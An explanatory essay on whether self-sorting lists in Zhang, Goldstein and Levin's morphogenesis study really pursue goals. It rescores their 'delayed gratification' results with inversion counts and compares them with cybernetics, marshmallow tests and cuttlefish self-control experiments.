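# Do decentralised algorithms pursue goals, or do we only describe them that way?

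## What is the dispute about?

In a decentralised algorithm, many parts carry out a procedure together, each acting on local information, and no part directs the whole. Ants laying a trail to food work in roughly this way, and so do the cells of a growing embryo. People often describe such systems as having aims, saying that the colony is looking for sugar or that the embryo is trying to make a hand. Philosophers of biology have long asked whether such descriptions state facts about the colony or the embryo. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) gave this question a very small test case when they claimed that lists of numbers which sort themselves into order show "delayed gratification".

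The researchers mean an ability to move away from a goal for a while and gain more later. In their computer experiments, they kept a running score of how orderly each list was. Sometimes the score fell for some steps and then climbed again. For two of the three sorting rules they tried, the gain after a fall, relative to the size of the fall, grew on average as they added more faulty numbers that did not move.

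Some readers understandably consider this a discovery. When a living cell gets round an obstacle, an undiscovered molecule may have steered it. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, and his co-authors chose sorting because it leaves no room for a hidden mechanism. The code is short, students have learned it for decades, and it contains no instruction for dealing with a faulty number. They borrow their standard from the psychologist William James, who contrasted magnets with lovers. Two magnets on either side of a piece of wood press against it forever, while Romeo, facing a wall, goes away from Juliet to find a way over. If they read their results correctly, a few lines of sorting code resemble Romeo more than the magnets.

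Other readers think "goal" is only a way of describing what the program does. The rules that the numbers follow don't use the score. The researchers calculated it from a recording of each run, so the "goal" from which the list retreats is a quantity on their graph. A critic can accept every figure they published and still insist that all that happened was that pairs of numbers changed places and a score went down and then up. Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They write that there is "no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules, but add that predicting such behaviour may require different concepts from those that describe the rules. The two sides agree about what the program did but disagree about what to call it and whether the name has any consequences.

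### Sorting without a sorter

Sorting a list means putting its items in order, for instance from smallest to largest. To line up a class by height, a teacher can look along the line and move children one at a time. She can also tell every child to swap places with the neighbour on their right if that neighbour is shorter, or with the one on their left if that neighbour is taller. If three children of heights 3, 1 and 2 stand in that order, the tallest swaps first with the shortest, giving 1, 3, 2, and then with the child of middle height, giving 1, 2, 3. After that no child has a reason to move, and none of them had to see the whole line or know that it was finished.

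The teacher's second method is a decentralised algorithm, very close to bubble sort, the simplest of the three rules that Zhang and colleagues used. Each number in their lists has its own thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the others, and swaps places depending on the numbers next to it. They call this cell-view sorting because the numbers represent cells or organs arranging themselves along a body. They were partly inspired by an experiment in which researchers scrambled the positions of tadpoles' facial features, and the features moved to roughly their proper places as the tadpoles turned into frogs.

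Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a system that is not specified in the rules its parts follow. In motorway traffic, for example, each driver brakes when the car ahead slows down, which creates a jam that travels backwards along the road while every car in it moves forwards. No driver follows a rule about jams. Nobody supposes that the jam is trying to get somewhere, so emergence alone cannot settle whether decentralised algorithms pursue goals.

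Nobody in the dispute denies emergence. In a March 2026 forum post, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim complains that once every number has its own rule, the researcher is studying a population of small agents rather than the textbook algorithm. John Conway's Game of Life had shown in 1970 how much pattern such populations produce. The post is anonymous and has no replies, so it is weak support, and its complaint concerns only the novelty of the work. The complaint also fits one of the paper's findings better than the other. It is about how numbers with the same rule cluster together in mixed lists. The other finding, delayed gratification, also appeared in the ordinary, centrally directed versions of the algorithms, so the switch to many agents cannot be its whole cause.

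### Three things called a goal

A good deal of the disagreement comes from the word "goal" itself, which people use for at least three different things.

A clock exists to tell the time. That is its designer's purpose, and it remains the purpose of a clock that has stopped.

A cup of tea left on a table cools to room temperature and then stops cooling. Room temperature is its end state, the state in which a process stops or settles, whether or not anyone or anything was trying to reach it.

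A dog that smells food behind a fence runs along the fence until it finds a gap. Most people would say that the dog itself is acting to get the food, and changes its route to do so. Goal-directedness means acting to reach a particular state, by different routes if necessary. The dispute is about what a system must have to be goal-directed.

The purpose of a behaviour and the state that an animal steers towards can differ, even when the behaviour comes from natural selection rather than a designer. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which rise and sink in the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lamps can show that the plankton are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Okasha thinks the behaviour probably spread because of an advantage that goes along with light, such as safety from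 predators, in which case its purpose would be that safety rather than constant light.

In the sorting experiments, the designer's purpose, the end state and the supposed goal are usually the same, so they are easy to confuse. The programmer wrote the code to produce ascending order, the process normally stops there, and Zhang and colleagues take the numbers to be working towards it. Evidence that a list reliably ends up in order is therefore evidence that the code does its job and that order is an end state, but it can also be mistaken for evidence that the list was pursuing order. The three can differ when some numbers are faulty. When an immovable number was in the way, lists commonly stopped with some numbers still out of place, so the end state was no longer what the programmer intended. We can't tell from where a list stopped whether it had been pursuing order and failed.

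Zhang and colleagues define a goal, in their minimal sense, as a "target state" that a system can still reach, at least to some degree, when various difficulties get in its way. The tea fits a loose reading of this definition, since it still returns to room temperature after someone reheats it or drops in an ice cube. A strict reading excludes the tea because room temperature was never its target, but that reading depends on the word "target", which the definition leaves unexplained. Zhang and colleagues call their definition cybernetic, and researchers in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines, did offer an explanation of what makes a state a target.

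### Timers and thermostats

Suppose a heater runs on a timer for two hours and then shuts off. If somebody opens a window, the heater still runs for only two hours and the room ends up cold. Engineers call this an open loop, because the device doesn't measure how far the result is from the target. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the room's temperature, comparing it with a setting, and running the heater for as long as the room is too cold. If the window is open, the thermostat runs the heater longer, and the room still gets warm if the heater is strong enough.

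In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that purpose, in animals and machines alike, is this sort of correction, which they called negative feedback. According to abstractmachine, a website that traces the idea through the history of computing, they grouped the clock with the roulette wheel as a machine without purpose, because a clock arrives at an outcome by design but does not adjust its behaviour in relation to a goal. This separates the designer's purpose from the machine's own, and anyone can check the difference by examining the mechanism.

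Defining goal-directedness by feedback has also been criticised. Okasha reports that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought feedback only makes a goal-directed process more precise. Okasha adds that a salmon can swim towards the stream where it was born after that stream has dried up, and a goal that no longer exists is hard to account for with a definition based on feedback alone.

Still, by Zhang and colleagues' own account, the model in their sorting paper lacks the feedback they see in embryos. In the introduction, they say that the formation of a body is more than "open-loop emergence", because tissues correct their errors until they reach the right shape. In the discussion, they describe the rules their numbers follow as "purely open-loop with no feedback", with no step that checks whether a move had the desired effect. They regard this as the remarkable part, since goal-seeking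 appeared without any monitoring, and they suggest that monitoring might have done harm by forbidding the backward steps. Someone who accepts the 1943 account will instead conclude that a system with no feedback about order does not have order as a goal, even if its graph suggests otherwise.

Both conclusions may rest on too simple a description of the rules, because whether the system is open-loop or closed-loop depends on the target. A number takes a measurement when it compares itself with its neighbour. If the pair is out of order, the number tries to swap, and it goes on comparing afterwards. The loop therefore looks closed for the target "in order with my neighbour", but for the target "the whole list in order" it is open under two of the three rules, because no number following them ever measures the order of the whole list. The third rule, cell-view insertion sort, is a mixed case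 because a number moves left only if the numbers to its left are already in order. Each number therefore checks part of the list, and the number at the far right checks all the others. The delayed gratification that Zhang and colleagues report concerns the whole list.

### Three ways the goal could come from the description

The suspicion that a goal exists only in our description of an algorithm can mean several things, and a reply to one of them may not answer the others.

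The claim that we only describe these algorithms as pursuing goals can mean that the goal-like behaviour appears only under one choice of measure. A car following hairpin bends down a mountain to a town in the valley sometimes gets farther from the town in a straight line, even though its distance along the road shrinks the whole way. Someone who plots only the straight-line distance will see the car retreat and then gain, and might credit the driver with patience. We can test for this by scoring a recording of the same run with another reasonable measure of progress. If the retreat vanishes, it came from the choice of measure.

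Saying that we only describe these algorithms as pursuing goals can instead mean that the goal comes from the words we use. Zhang and colleagues write that each cell in one of their algorithms has an ideal position to which it "wants to move", and that cells have preferences about their neighbours. Readers who have already met these wants and preferences are unlikely to be surprised by a goal later on. To test whether the wording matters, we can rewrite the account without the loaded words and see whether it explains or predicts any less. Rescoring the data would not help.

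Okasha describes a case in which the plain account proved correct. *Portia* spiders hunt by making detours, even when a detour takes the prey out of sight, and they appear to study the terrain before they set off, which looks like planning. Experiments showed that the spider turns at each moment according to a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision. The detours were real, and would have been found under any choice of measure, but observers had added the plan. Okasha thinks this made the animal harder to understand. He also cites psychological studies which suggest that people see purpose where there is none from an early age, a tendency scientists may share.

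The third possibility, and the hardest to pin down, is that the goal exists only relative to an observer who finds it useful. Sailors can find south by the Southern Cross, even though its stars lie at very different distances from the Earth and form a cross only when seen from somewhere near the Earth. A goal might likewise depend on the observer and still be useful. This has to be tested by comparing predictions. One observer would forecast the system's behaviour in new cases from its goal and another from its rules, and we would record how often each was right and how much work each needed. The result may depend on the observer, because talk of goals may greatly help a person working with a pencil but is no help to a computer that can run the rules instantly.

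Some hold that no test for goals can be independent of the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider attempts to find goals in artificial agents from their behaviour or internal states, and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Levin himself accepts some of this dependence. *Technological approach to mind everywhere, after Levin (2022)*, a set of notes on his TAME framework, quotes him as holding that estimates of a system's intelligence are "observer-dependent", and also that experiment must determine how much agency a system has. These statements are compatible, because experiment can show how well a description serves a given observer. But such an experiment measures a relation between system and observer, which may disappoint a reader who wanted to know what is in the list by itself.

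### The main positions

Levin holds that goals come in degrees and that experiments show how far any given system has them. In a 2020 essay with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted in Mind Matters (2020), he rejects the view that humans have real goals and everything else has only "as if" ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, look for a measurable mark of the cognitive in how efficiently living systems search for solutions. The programme has bitter opponents within biology. The systems biologist Johannes Jaeger called his reply "Why TAME is lame", and the Footnotes2Plato blog post *Some philosophical implications of Michael Levin's new paradigm biology* (2024) describes the reply as caustic.

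Dennett himself thinks a goal is real to the extent that attributing it to a system yields good predictions. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued that goals belong to the observer's description of a living system and play no part in how the system works. A fourth group holds that a system must have a particular internal organisation or history to have goals. For Mayr, this was a program produced by evolution that guides the process to its endpoint. Okasha doubts that genomes contain any such program. He thinks the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about, though he leaves open whether this would cover everything biologists call goal-directed.

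The sorting rules are an awkward case for that last requirement. Under two of the three rules, a number stores nothing about where it should end up. Under the third, cell-view selection sort, each number stores a target position and revises it when a smaller number already sits there. If any numbers in these experiments have an inner state that represents their goal, it is the ones following selection sort. Yet selection sort is the rule for which Zhang and colleagues found no clear tendency to backtrack more when more faulty numbers stood in the way.

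## Does the backtracking survive a change of measure?

Sortedness, the score that fell and recovered in the experiments, is the share of numbers that are larger than the number just before them. A number can be forty places from its correct position without lowering the score, as long as the number on its left is smaller. Before we conclude that a list backtracked, we should score the same run with a measure that accounts for the order of the whole list.

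Zhang and colleagues did not do this. Unless a source is named, the calculations below are new, derived from their published rules and averages, and a reader can repeat most of them by hand.

### Counting every pair

An inversion is a pair of numbers, adjacent or not, in the wrong order. The list 2, 4, 1, 3 has three: 2 comes before 1, 4 before 1, and 4 before 3. A sorted list has none, and a list of n numbers in reverse order has the most possible, n(n − 1)/2, which is 4,950 for the lists of 100 in the sorting experiments. *Summary analysis of basic sorting algorithms*, part of an online course on data structures, uses inversions to explain why simple sorting methods are slow. It describes the number of inversions as one measure of how sorted a list is, though not the only one, and says that swapping two neighbours in the wrong order removes at most one inversion.

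The swap removes exactly one inversion. If x stands directly before y and is larger, swapping them puts that pair in order. Every other number stays on the same side of both x and y, so no other pair changes its order.

Bubble sort and insertion sort make only swaps of this kind, so the number of inversions falls by one at every swap and never rises. Computer Things' *When would you ever want bubblesort?* (2023) suggests bubble sort for video games because each swap leaves the list more ordered, which is useful when a program may have time for only a little sorting before it must draw the next frame.

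The published averages are consistent with each swap removing one inversion. If each swap does, a run needs as many swaps as the list had inversions at the start. In a random list, each pair has an even chance of being in the wrong order, so 100 numbers start with 2,475 inversions on average. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 2,448.8 swaps for cell-view bubble sort, 2,482.8 for cell-view insertion sort, and 2,476.0 for lists that mix the two. These averages differ from 2,475 by no more than chance would produce in 100 random lists.

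These two rules always sorted the lists in the fewest neighbour swaps possible, so the backtracking was not a detour in the usual sense of a longer route.

### A retreat with nothing in the way

The list 2, 4, 1, 3 has only one pair of neighbours in the wrong order, 4 and 1, so both rules must swap them first. Here is a complete run with no frozen cells, as Zhang and colleagues call the faulty numbers.

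| List | Inversions | Neighbouring pairs in order | Sortedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 3 | 2 | 75% |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

(The formula for sortedness counts the first number as in order, which is why one correct pair out of three gives 50%.)

Sortedness drops by 25 points and then climbs by 50. The delayed-gratification index is the subsequent rise minus the fall, divided by the fall, so this run scores (50 − 25)/25 = 1. In a figure caption, Zhang and colleagues describe the index as the ratio of rise to fall, which would make the score 2. By either definition the list shows "delayed gratification", although there was no obstacle to get around and every swap removed an inversion.

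Swapping two neighbours that are out of order adds one to the count of correct pairs, but it can also break the pair on either side, or both. The count falls exactly when both outer neighbours have values between the two swapped numbers, as 2 and 3 lie between 1 and 4. In a random list, about one in six of the available swaps away from the ends meets this condition, so drops in sortedness are routine.

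Inversions might be an unusually flattering measure, so we can also add up how far each number is from its final place. This total never rises either. In the table's run it goes 6, 4, 2, 0. In general, swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order can leave the total unchanged but can't raise it, because if one of them moves away from its final place, the other must move closer.

### What a frozen cell changes

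Frozen cells do not change any of this for bubble and insertion sort. An immovable frozen cell takes part in no swaps, so a number that can only swap with its neighbour cannot get past it. Numbers that start to the left of the cell stay there, and bubble sort sorts the stretches on either side separately.

Each stretch ends up in order, so only the numbers at the walls are still out of place relative to their neighbours. Assuming the frozen cells sit at random positions, lists of 100 should finish with an average of 1.90 errors for one wall, 3.67 for two and 5.35 for three. Zhang and colleagues report 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37. Their figures would be lower if bubble sort could get round a wall.

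Insertion sort does worse because its written rule lets a number move only when everything to its left is in order. Once one number is stuck behind a wall, the numbers to its right never meet that condition, so they stop too.

Bubble sort can still fully sort a list with one movable frozen cell, as it did in the experiments. The frozen cell starts no swaps, but an active neighbour can start one with it. Two adjacent movable frozen cells in the wrong order get stuck, because neither starts a swap. Under insertion sort, only the number on the right of a pair starts a swap, so a movable frozen cell that belongs farther left stays where it is and blocks the numbers behind it. In all these cases, a number either swaps or waits, and never takes a detour.

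Selection sort is different because a number can swap directly with a larger one that occupies its target position, even if the two aren't adjacent. Take the list 3, 2, 1, where the 2 can't move. Bubble sort can't make any swaps. Under selection sort, the 1 belongs in the first position, so it swaps with the 3, which leaves the list in order. The swap does get past an obstacle, but it involves no step back on either measure, since inversions fall from three to none and correctly ordered adjacent pairs rise from none to two.

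Zhang and colleagues illustrate going round a frozen cell with a short list in which 3 cannot move to its target, the third position, so it moves to the fourth. Sortedness drops until 5 and 6 swap. One list that fits their description is 1, 2, 4, 6, 3, 5 with the 4 frozen. Moving 3 to the fourth position gives 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5, and swapping 5 and 6 gives 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6. The number of correct neighbouring pairs goes from 4 to 3 and back to 4, while the number of inversions falls from 3 to 2 to 1. In this list, 3 stops next to the frozen cell without getting past it, and the drop in sortedness that is supposed to show it going round comes from 6 landing directly in front of 5.

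Selection sort could add inversions in another run only if a number's target could end up to its right, because the rule would then swap a pair that was already in order. When a number swaps with a larger one to its left, inversions always fall, by one plus two for every number that lies between them in both position and value. Every target starts at the far left and moves right when a swap is refused, and Zhang and colleagues write that numbers stop making comparisons once they are on target. That suggests a target never passes its number, but the written description may not cover every case, so we can be sure only by checking the published code.

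### The index rises with the number of frozen cells

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They write that a random walker also moves away from its destination sometimes, so backtracking counts as problem-solving only if it comes in response to barriers. To test this, they compared runs with different numbers of frozen cells. The average index for cell-view bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three, and for insertion sort it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. This increase seems hard to explain if backtracking is only an artefact of the score.

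The effect grows with the number of frozen cells, which is the best argument for Zhang and colleagues' reading, and the four-number example doesn't rebut it. But most of the effect is present without any frozen cells. The value with none is about two-thirds of the value with three for bubble sort, and over nine-tenths for insertion sort. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 100 runs but no statistical test of the trend.

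The trend appears under the two rules that cannot get round a wall, but there was no clear trend under selection sort, which can jump over one. This is also the opposite of what we would expect if the index measured skill at getting round obstacles.

Any other explanation for the rise in the index may depend on which kind of frozen cell these runs contained. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds when they measured errors, but for the backtracking runs they report only how many cells were frozen, not which kind.

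Suppose some elements of the list were immovable and acted as walls, so that numbers on opposite sides of a wall never traded places. One wall at a random position cuts the average number of swaps that bubble sort makes by about a third, and three walls cut it by more than 60 percent. Sortedness still climbs almost as far as it does without walls, from about 50 percent to within a few points of 100 percent. If fewer swaps bring fewer drops in sortedness, an index that divides the gain by the drops would rise because the walls reduce the number of swaps.

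If the frozen cells were movable, bubble sort removes as many inversions with one frozen cell as with none. The frozen cell can still change which swap comes first, which affects the score. In the list 2, 4, 3, 1, two swaps are possible at the start, and sorting takes four swaps either way. If 4 and 3 swap first, the count of correct neighbouring pairs goes 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and never falls. If 3 and 1 swap first, the list becomes 2, 4, 1, 3 and the retreat shown in the table follows.

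If each number able to start a swap is equally likely to go first, and 3, which could go either way, picks a side at random, the retreat happens in half of all runs. Freezing the 4 raises this to three-quarters, because 4 can no longer start the swap that avoids the retreat. Freezing the 1 lowers it to a quarter. So a frozen cell can raise or lower the index without any cell taking a detour.

A defender of the paper might point out that the number 3 in this example starts in its final place, leaves, and comes back. This is a kind of retreat, and we can see it without scoring the whole list. But 3 moves this way in every possible run, with or without a frozen cell, because 4 and 1 both have to get past it.

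No one has shown that either explanation produces the published figures. The effect of walls on bubble sort is at least in the right direction. The effect of timing could be in either direction in a list of 100, and insertion sort, which allows much less freedom in the order of swaps, may need a separate explanation.

### The missing null model

Simulating a null model would do much to settle this. A null model is a system built without the property in question, which researchers run to see whether it produces the same measurement anyway. The program would list every neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order, leave out those that the frozen cells prevent from swapping, swap one of the rest at random, and repeat until none was left. It would run with the same numbers of frozen cells as Zhang and colleagues used, with each kind tested separately, and compute the index exactly as they did.

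If the null model's index also rose from about 0.24 to about 0.37, removing inversions in an arbitrary order would be enough to explain the rise under bubble sort. If the null model's index stayed flat, the rise would depend on something about the order in which the numbers act, which would be worth investigating. Insertion sort needs a version of the null model that respects its extra condition about the numbers to the left.

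An obvious objection is that this null model is very nearly bubble sort, so someone who already thinks bubble sort delays gratification could answer that the random swapper does too. That position is consistent, but it would apply "delayed gratification" to any process that puts things in order one pair at a time. It would also give up the idea that backtracking is a special response to barriers, which was the researchers' own condition for calling it problem-solving.

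A further test avoids the complaint. If numbers backtrack because of frozen cells, swaps that lower sortedness should be more common near those cells than elsewhere, even after accounting for the values of the numbers there. Zhang and colleagues recorded every step of every run, so they could check this.

Nobody appears to have published either analysis. Zhang and colleagues ran a negative control for the clustering by mixing two identical rules under different labels, but they report no equivalent for backtracking. The forum post by vladiim, prompted by Brett Hall's criticism on a podcast, doesn't discuss backtracking.

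The online re-implementations don't fill the gap. *Truth Bubbles* applies the analysis to radix sort, a method that orders numbers digit by digit, and reports "perfect" delayed gratification, with recovery from the only drop in sortedness without frozen cells and from all five drops with them. But any run that ends fully sorted finishes at the maximum score, so it must recover from every drop, and a 100% recovery rate isn't evidence of delayed gratification. An unofficial demonstration, *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, is meant to show how the system navigates "static defects", but its rule lets numbers swap only with their neighbours, and it contains no measurements.

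### Is either measure the right one?

The rules mention neither inversions nor sortedness, so a defender of the paper can fairly ask why a measure that shows no backtracking should count for more than one that does.

A researcher interested in neighbours has good reason to plot sortedness, because it counts neighbouring pairs. Bubble sort works by comparing each number with its neighbours, and neighbours also matter in the biology that the model is meant to represent. On Zhang and colleagues' account, a tissue's identity determines which neighbours it expects, and cells stop moving once they have them.

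Inversions are a better measure, though, of whether the list took a detour. When only neighbours can swap, the number of inversions is exactly the number of swaps still needed. It corresponds to the distance the car on the mountain has left to drive, while sortedness is closer to the straight-line distance. A real fall in sortedness therefore does not mean that the list needs more swaps.

This argument depends on which moves the rule allows, and it leads to a different result for selection sort. The natural distance for that rule is the fewest swaps needed to sort the list if any two numbers could trade places. For 100 numbers that is never more than 99, and each swap changes it by exactly one, up or down. Cell-view selection sort made 1,095.5 swaps on average with no frozen cells, so at least nearly 500 of them must have been steps backwards. The experiments therefore do contain backward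 steps on a measure that fits the rule, but these happen without frozen cells, and under the rule whose index showed no clear response to them.

### What a falling quantity can show

The number of inversions under bubble sort is an example of a Lyapunov function, which is a number that we can calculate from the present state of a system and that never rises as the system runs. Other examples are the total energy of a marble rolling to rest in a bowl and the temperature difference between the cup of tea from earlier and the room.

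Such a function can prove that a process ends. The number of inversions is a whole number that drops by one at each swap and cannot go below zero. Any run of bubble sort on 100 numbers must therefore stop within 4,950 swaps, whatever order the swaps come in. Without frozen cells, it stops only when no neighbours are in the wrong order, so it reliably sorts the list from any starting order. If a frozen cell is in the way, inversions still fall at every swap, but the process stops before they reach zero.

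Counting inversions also undermines the comparison with Romeo. By that measure, bubble sort never moves further from sorted order, and it stops when it meets an obstacle, as James's magnets do.

However, a quantity that only falls doesn't prove that a system has no goal. When Romeo climbs over the wall to reach Juliet, every step brings him closer if we measure along his route. For any process that is certain to finish, we could define "steps remaining", which falls at every step. Engineers look for Lyapunov functions when they design controllers, including controllers that measure their distance from a target. Karl Friston's theory of active inference even starts from a falling quantity, free energy, which living things act to keep low. *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms* applies his ideas to the sorting results.

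Marbles and thermostats both have a quantity that falls, so having one doesn't distinguish things that pursue goals from things that merely settle. But for bubble and insertion sort, such a quantity does remove the reason to think that a list gave up progress to get around an obstacle. Anyone who claims that these lists pursue order needs evidence other than the backtracking.

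## What does delayed gratification require in children and animals?

Zhang and colleagues combined two ideas from psychology that have separate histories. Psychologists use "delayed gratification" for what a child does when she leaves one sweet alone to get two. The example of Romeo at the wall comes from James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) and doesn't involve waiting.

James compares Romeo with iron filings. When nothing is in the way, filings fly straight to a magnet and Romeo goes just as straight to Juliet. They differ only when there is an obstacle. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it reaches the end depends on accident. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed", and he can change his path as often as he has to.

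James's test in this passage is whether a system can reach the same end by different means. Delay is not part of the test, and James even writes that Romeo "soon" finds his way round. Romeo also has nothing to give up. If Rosaline, whom he loved before Juliet, were on his side of the wall, he would have to choose between a lesser reward now and a greater one later.

### Children and marshmallows

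Walter Mischel and his colleagues began to study such choices at Stanford University's Bing Nursery School in the late 1960s. In the best-known version of the experiment, an adult puts a marshmallow in front of a child and leaves the room. If the child hasn't eaten it when the adult comes back, perhaps 15 minutes later, the child gets a second one. Some versions also give the child a bell. *Inhibitory Dimensions and Delay of Gratification* describes one with a plate of two treats and a plate of ten, in which a child who rings the bell brings the experimenter back early but gets only the two. The bell makes waiting a decision, because the child can end the wait at any moment.

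Mischel's team ran many variations of the experiment. According to *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification*, a later study of the same group of children, in the challenging variations the researchers left the treats in plain view and the children had to think up their own ways of coping with the wait. Longer waiting times were most strongly linked to better self-regulation as a teenager in these variations.

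Children also wait longer when they have reason to expect the second treat. In an experiment from *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children in one condition waited an average of 734 seconds out of a possible 900. In two other conditions, which involved failed commitments, the averages were 535 and 394 seconds. The prize was still a second marshmallow, so a short wait need not mean that a child lacks self-control. The child may doubt that the marshmallow will come, and so have less reason to wait.

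Mischel's experiments became famous mostly because the time children waited seemed to predict how they did later in life. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) tested this with a new sample in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, focusing on children whose mothers had not completed college. Each additional minute of waiting at age four was associated with about a tenth of a standard deviation more achievement at age 15. That link was half the size of the one in the original studies, and it shrank by two-thirds when they controlled for other differences between the children. In a commentary on the paper, Barragan-Jason, Atance and colleagues (2019) say the link disappears after accounting for early social environment and demographic characteristics, which is a stronger claim than a two-thirds reduction. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed".

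A child who leaves a marshmallow alone for 15 minutes has delayed gratification, however well she later does at school. But these findings are a reason to be careful about inferring a general ability from a single number, and the same caution applies to the delayed-gratification index of a sorting list, which is also a single number.

### Cuttlefish and a door that never opens

An experimenter can't promise an animal a second marshmallow, so the animal has to learn from experience that something better is coming. Even then, it may change its behaviour for reasons other than self-control. In 2020, researchers showed that cuttlefish would pass up crab in the morning once they had learned that shrimp, which they much prefer, would come in the evening. ScienceAlert's *Cephalopods passed a cognitive test designed for human children* reports that Alexandra Schnell, then at the University of Cambridge,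 and her team found it hard to tell whether this involved self-control.

In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021) gave six common cuttlefish a choice between two foods. Each tank had two chambers with transparent doors, so the animals could see both foods. One chamber held a piece of raw king prawn, which cuttlefish will eat, and the other held a live grass shrimp, which they prefer. The animals had already learned that a door marked with a circle opened at once, one with a triangle opened after a delay, and one with a square stayed shut.

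In the main condition, the prawn was behind the circle and the shrimp behind the triangle. If a cuttlefish went for the prawn, the researchers immediately removed the shrimp, so it could have only one of the two. The delay started at ten seconds and increased in steps of ten. All six animals waited for the shrimp, and Schnell and colleagues report that their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Schnell writes in The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self control like chimps and crows* that rats, chickens and pigeons wait only a few seconds, whereas primates and some birds can wait for several minutes.

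In the control condition, the cuttlefish could see the shrimp behind the square but never get it, and they took the prawn without waiting. Schnell explained to Keartes, in *Clever Cuttlefish Have Passed the Marshmallow Test*, that this rules out two other explanations. The cuttlefish might have learned to wait whenever they were in the apparatus, or they might have stopped wanting prawn. In either case they would have left the prawn alone here too. The second explanation matters because a child who turns down an apple when chocolate is coming shows little self-control if she wouldn't have eaten the apple anyway.

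The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks* reports that six cuttlefish took part and two more refused. The small sample matters most for the finding that the cuttlefish that waited longest were also the quickest to learn which of two markers led to food, and to relearn it when the researchers switched the markers. It matters less for the main result, because every animal waited when the shrimp was obtainable and none waited when it wasn't.

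Experiments of this kind must let the subject choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and taking either must mean losing the other. They also need a control in which the larger reward never comes, to show that the subject was waiting for it. Other researchers describe the choice in much the same way. *Inhibitory control in teleost fish*, a review, calls for "an active decision between the two rewards". *Delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and young children* has a broader definition, under which an animal may put in more effort for the better reward instead of waiting longer, but it must still pass up a less valuable option.

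### Waiting, going round and rolling over

A dog that runs away from food it can see, to reach a gap in a fence, is making a detour. This looks like patience, and some researchers have used detours to measure self-control. One large comparison covered 567 animals from 36 species. Food lay inside a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to reach in from the side. Reaching straight for the food and hitting the cylinder counted as an error. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, admired the size of the data set but did not think it revealed how self-control evolved.

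Detour tasks and delay tasks differ in whether an animal is rewarded for giving in to impulse. An animal that reaches straight for the food in the cylinder gets nothing, so it has every reason to try something else, whereas a cuttlefish that swims straight for the prawn gets it. Romeo faces a detour, since pressing his face against the wall would win him nothing. He shows that he can vary his route, but his situation doesn't test whether he could turn down a smaller reward.

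An object can also get past a barrier without waiting or choosing a route. Suppose a ball rolls down a hill, over a bump 10 centimetres high, and ends up 30 centimetres below the top of the bump. If we measure progress by how low the ball is, it loses 10 and then gains 30, so its delayed-gratification index is (30 − 10)/10 = 2, higher than the published averages for bubble and insertion sort. The ball got over the bump because it was already moving. It would have climbed the same bump even if the ground on the other side had been level, with nothing to gain.

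Heat can also carry a material over barriers. The atoms in hot metal move at random, and some leave one arrangement, pass through a less stable one and settle into a more stable one. Zhang and colleagues note that people typically expect a system to need this kind of randomness to escape a dead end, and they consider it especially significant that their sorting rules contain none. But the ball also gets over the bump without randomness. Its total energy never rises, even at the bump, much as the number of inversions keeps falling under bubble sort while sortedness gets worse.

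### Could the list have taken the smaller reward?

The list 2, 4, 1, 3 starts at 75% sortedness, falls to 50% when 4 and 1 swap, and climbs to 100%. If this is delayed gratification, the smaller reward is presumably the 75% that the list already has, which leaving the list unchanged would preserve. But none of the rules allows that, because both bubble sort and insertion sort require 4 and 1 to swap. Children in the marshmallow test, by contrast, could ring a bell to stop waiting and take the smaller reward.

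When there are no frozen cells or only immovable ones, bubble sort gives up nothing by taking a quick gain first, even in a longer list, because every order of swaps leads to the same final list in the same number of swaps. In 2, 4, 1, 3, 6, 5, for example, it can begin by swapping 6 with 5, which raises sortedness at once, or 4 with 1, which lowers it. We might call the first a quick gain and the second an investment, but 4 and 1 can still swap after 6 and 5 do, and the list is in order after four swaps either way. A cuttlefish in the same position could eat the prawn and then have the shrimp as well, without waiting any longer for it. Bubble sort doesn't meet the broader definition either, which replaces delay with effort, because the runs that backtrack take no more swaps than those that don't.

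Insertion sort's condition about the numbers to the left allows at most one swap at any moment, so there is never a choice between two options, as there often is in bubble sort. Yet when no cells are frozen, insertion sort scores over four times as high as bubble sort on the index of "delayed gratification".

Selection sort works differently, but it also has no smaller reward. When a number can't move to its target position, its target changes and the algorithm attempts another move, so there is never an option to accept a smaller reward and stop.

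The larger reward is easier to find, since a sortedness of 100% is more than 75% and comes later. But there is no evidence that the list prefers 100%, apart from the fact that it ends up there. Cuttlefish choose shrimp over prawn when both are on offer, so researchers know their preference before the waiting begins. For the lists, the researchers decided that more sortedness was better and then plotted it.

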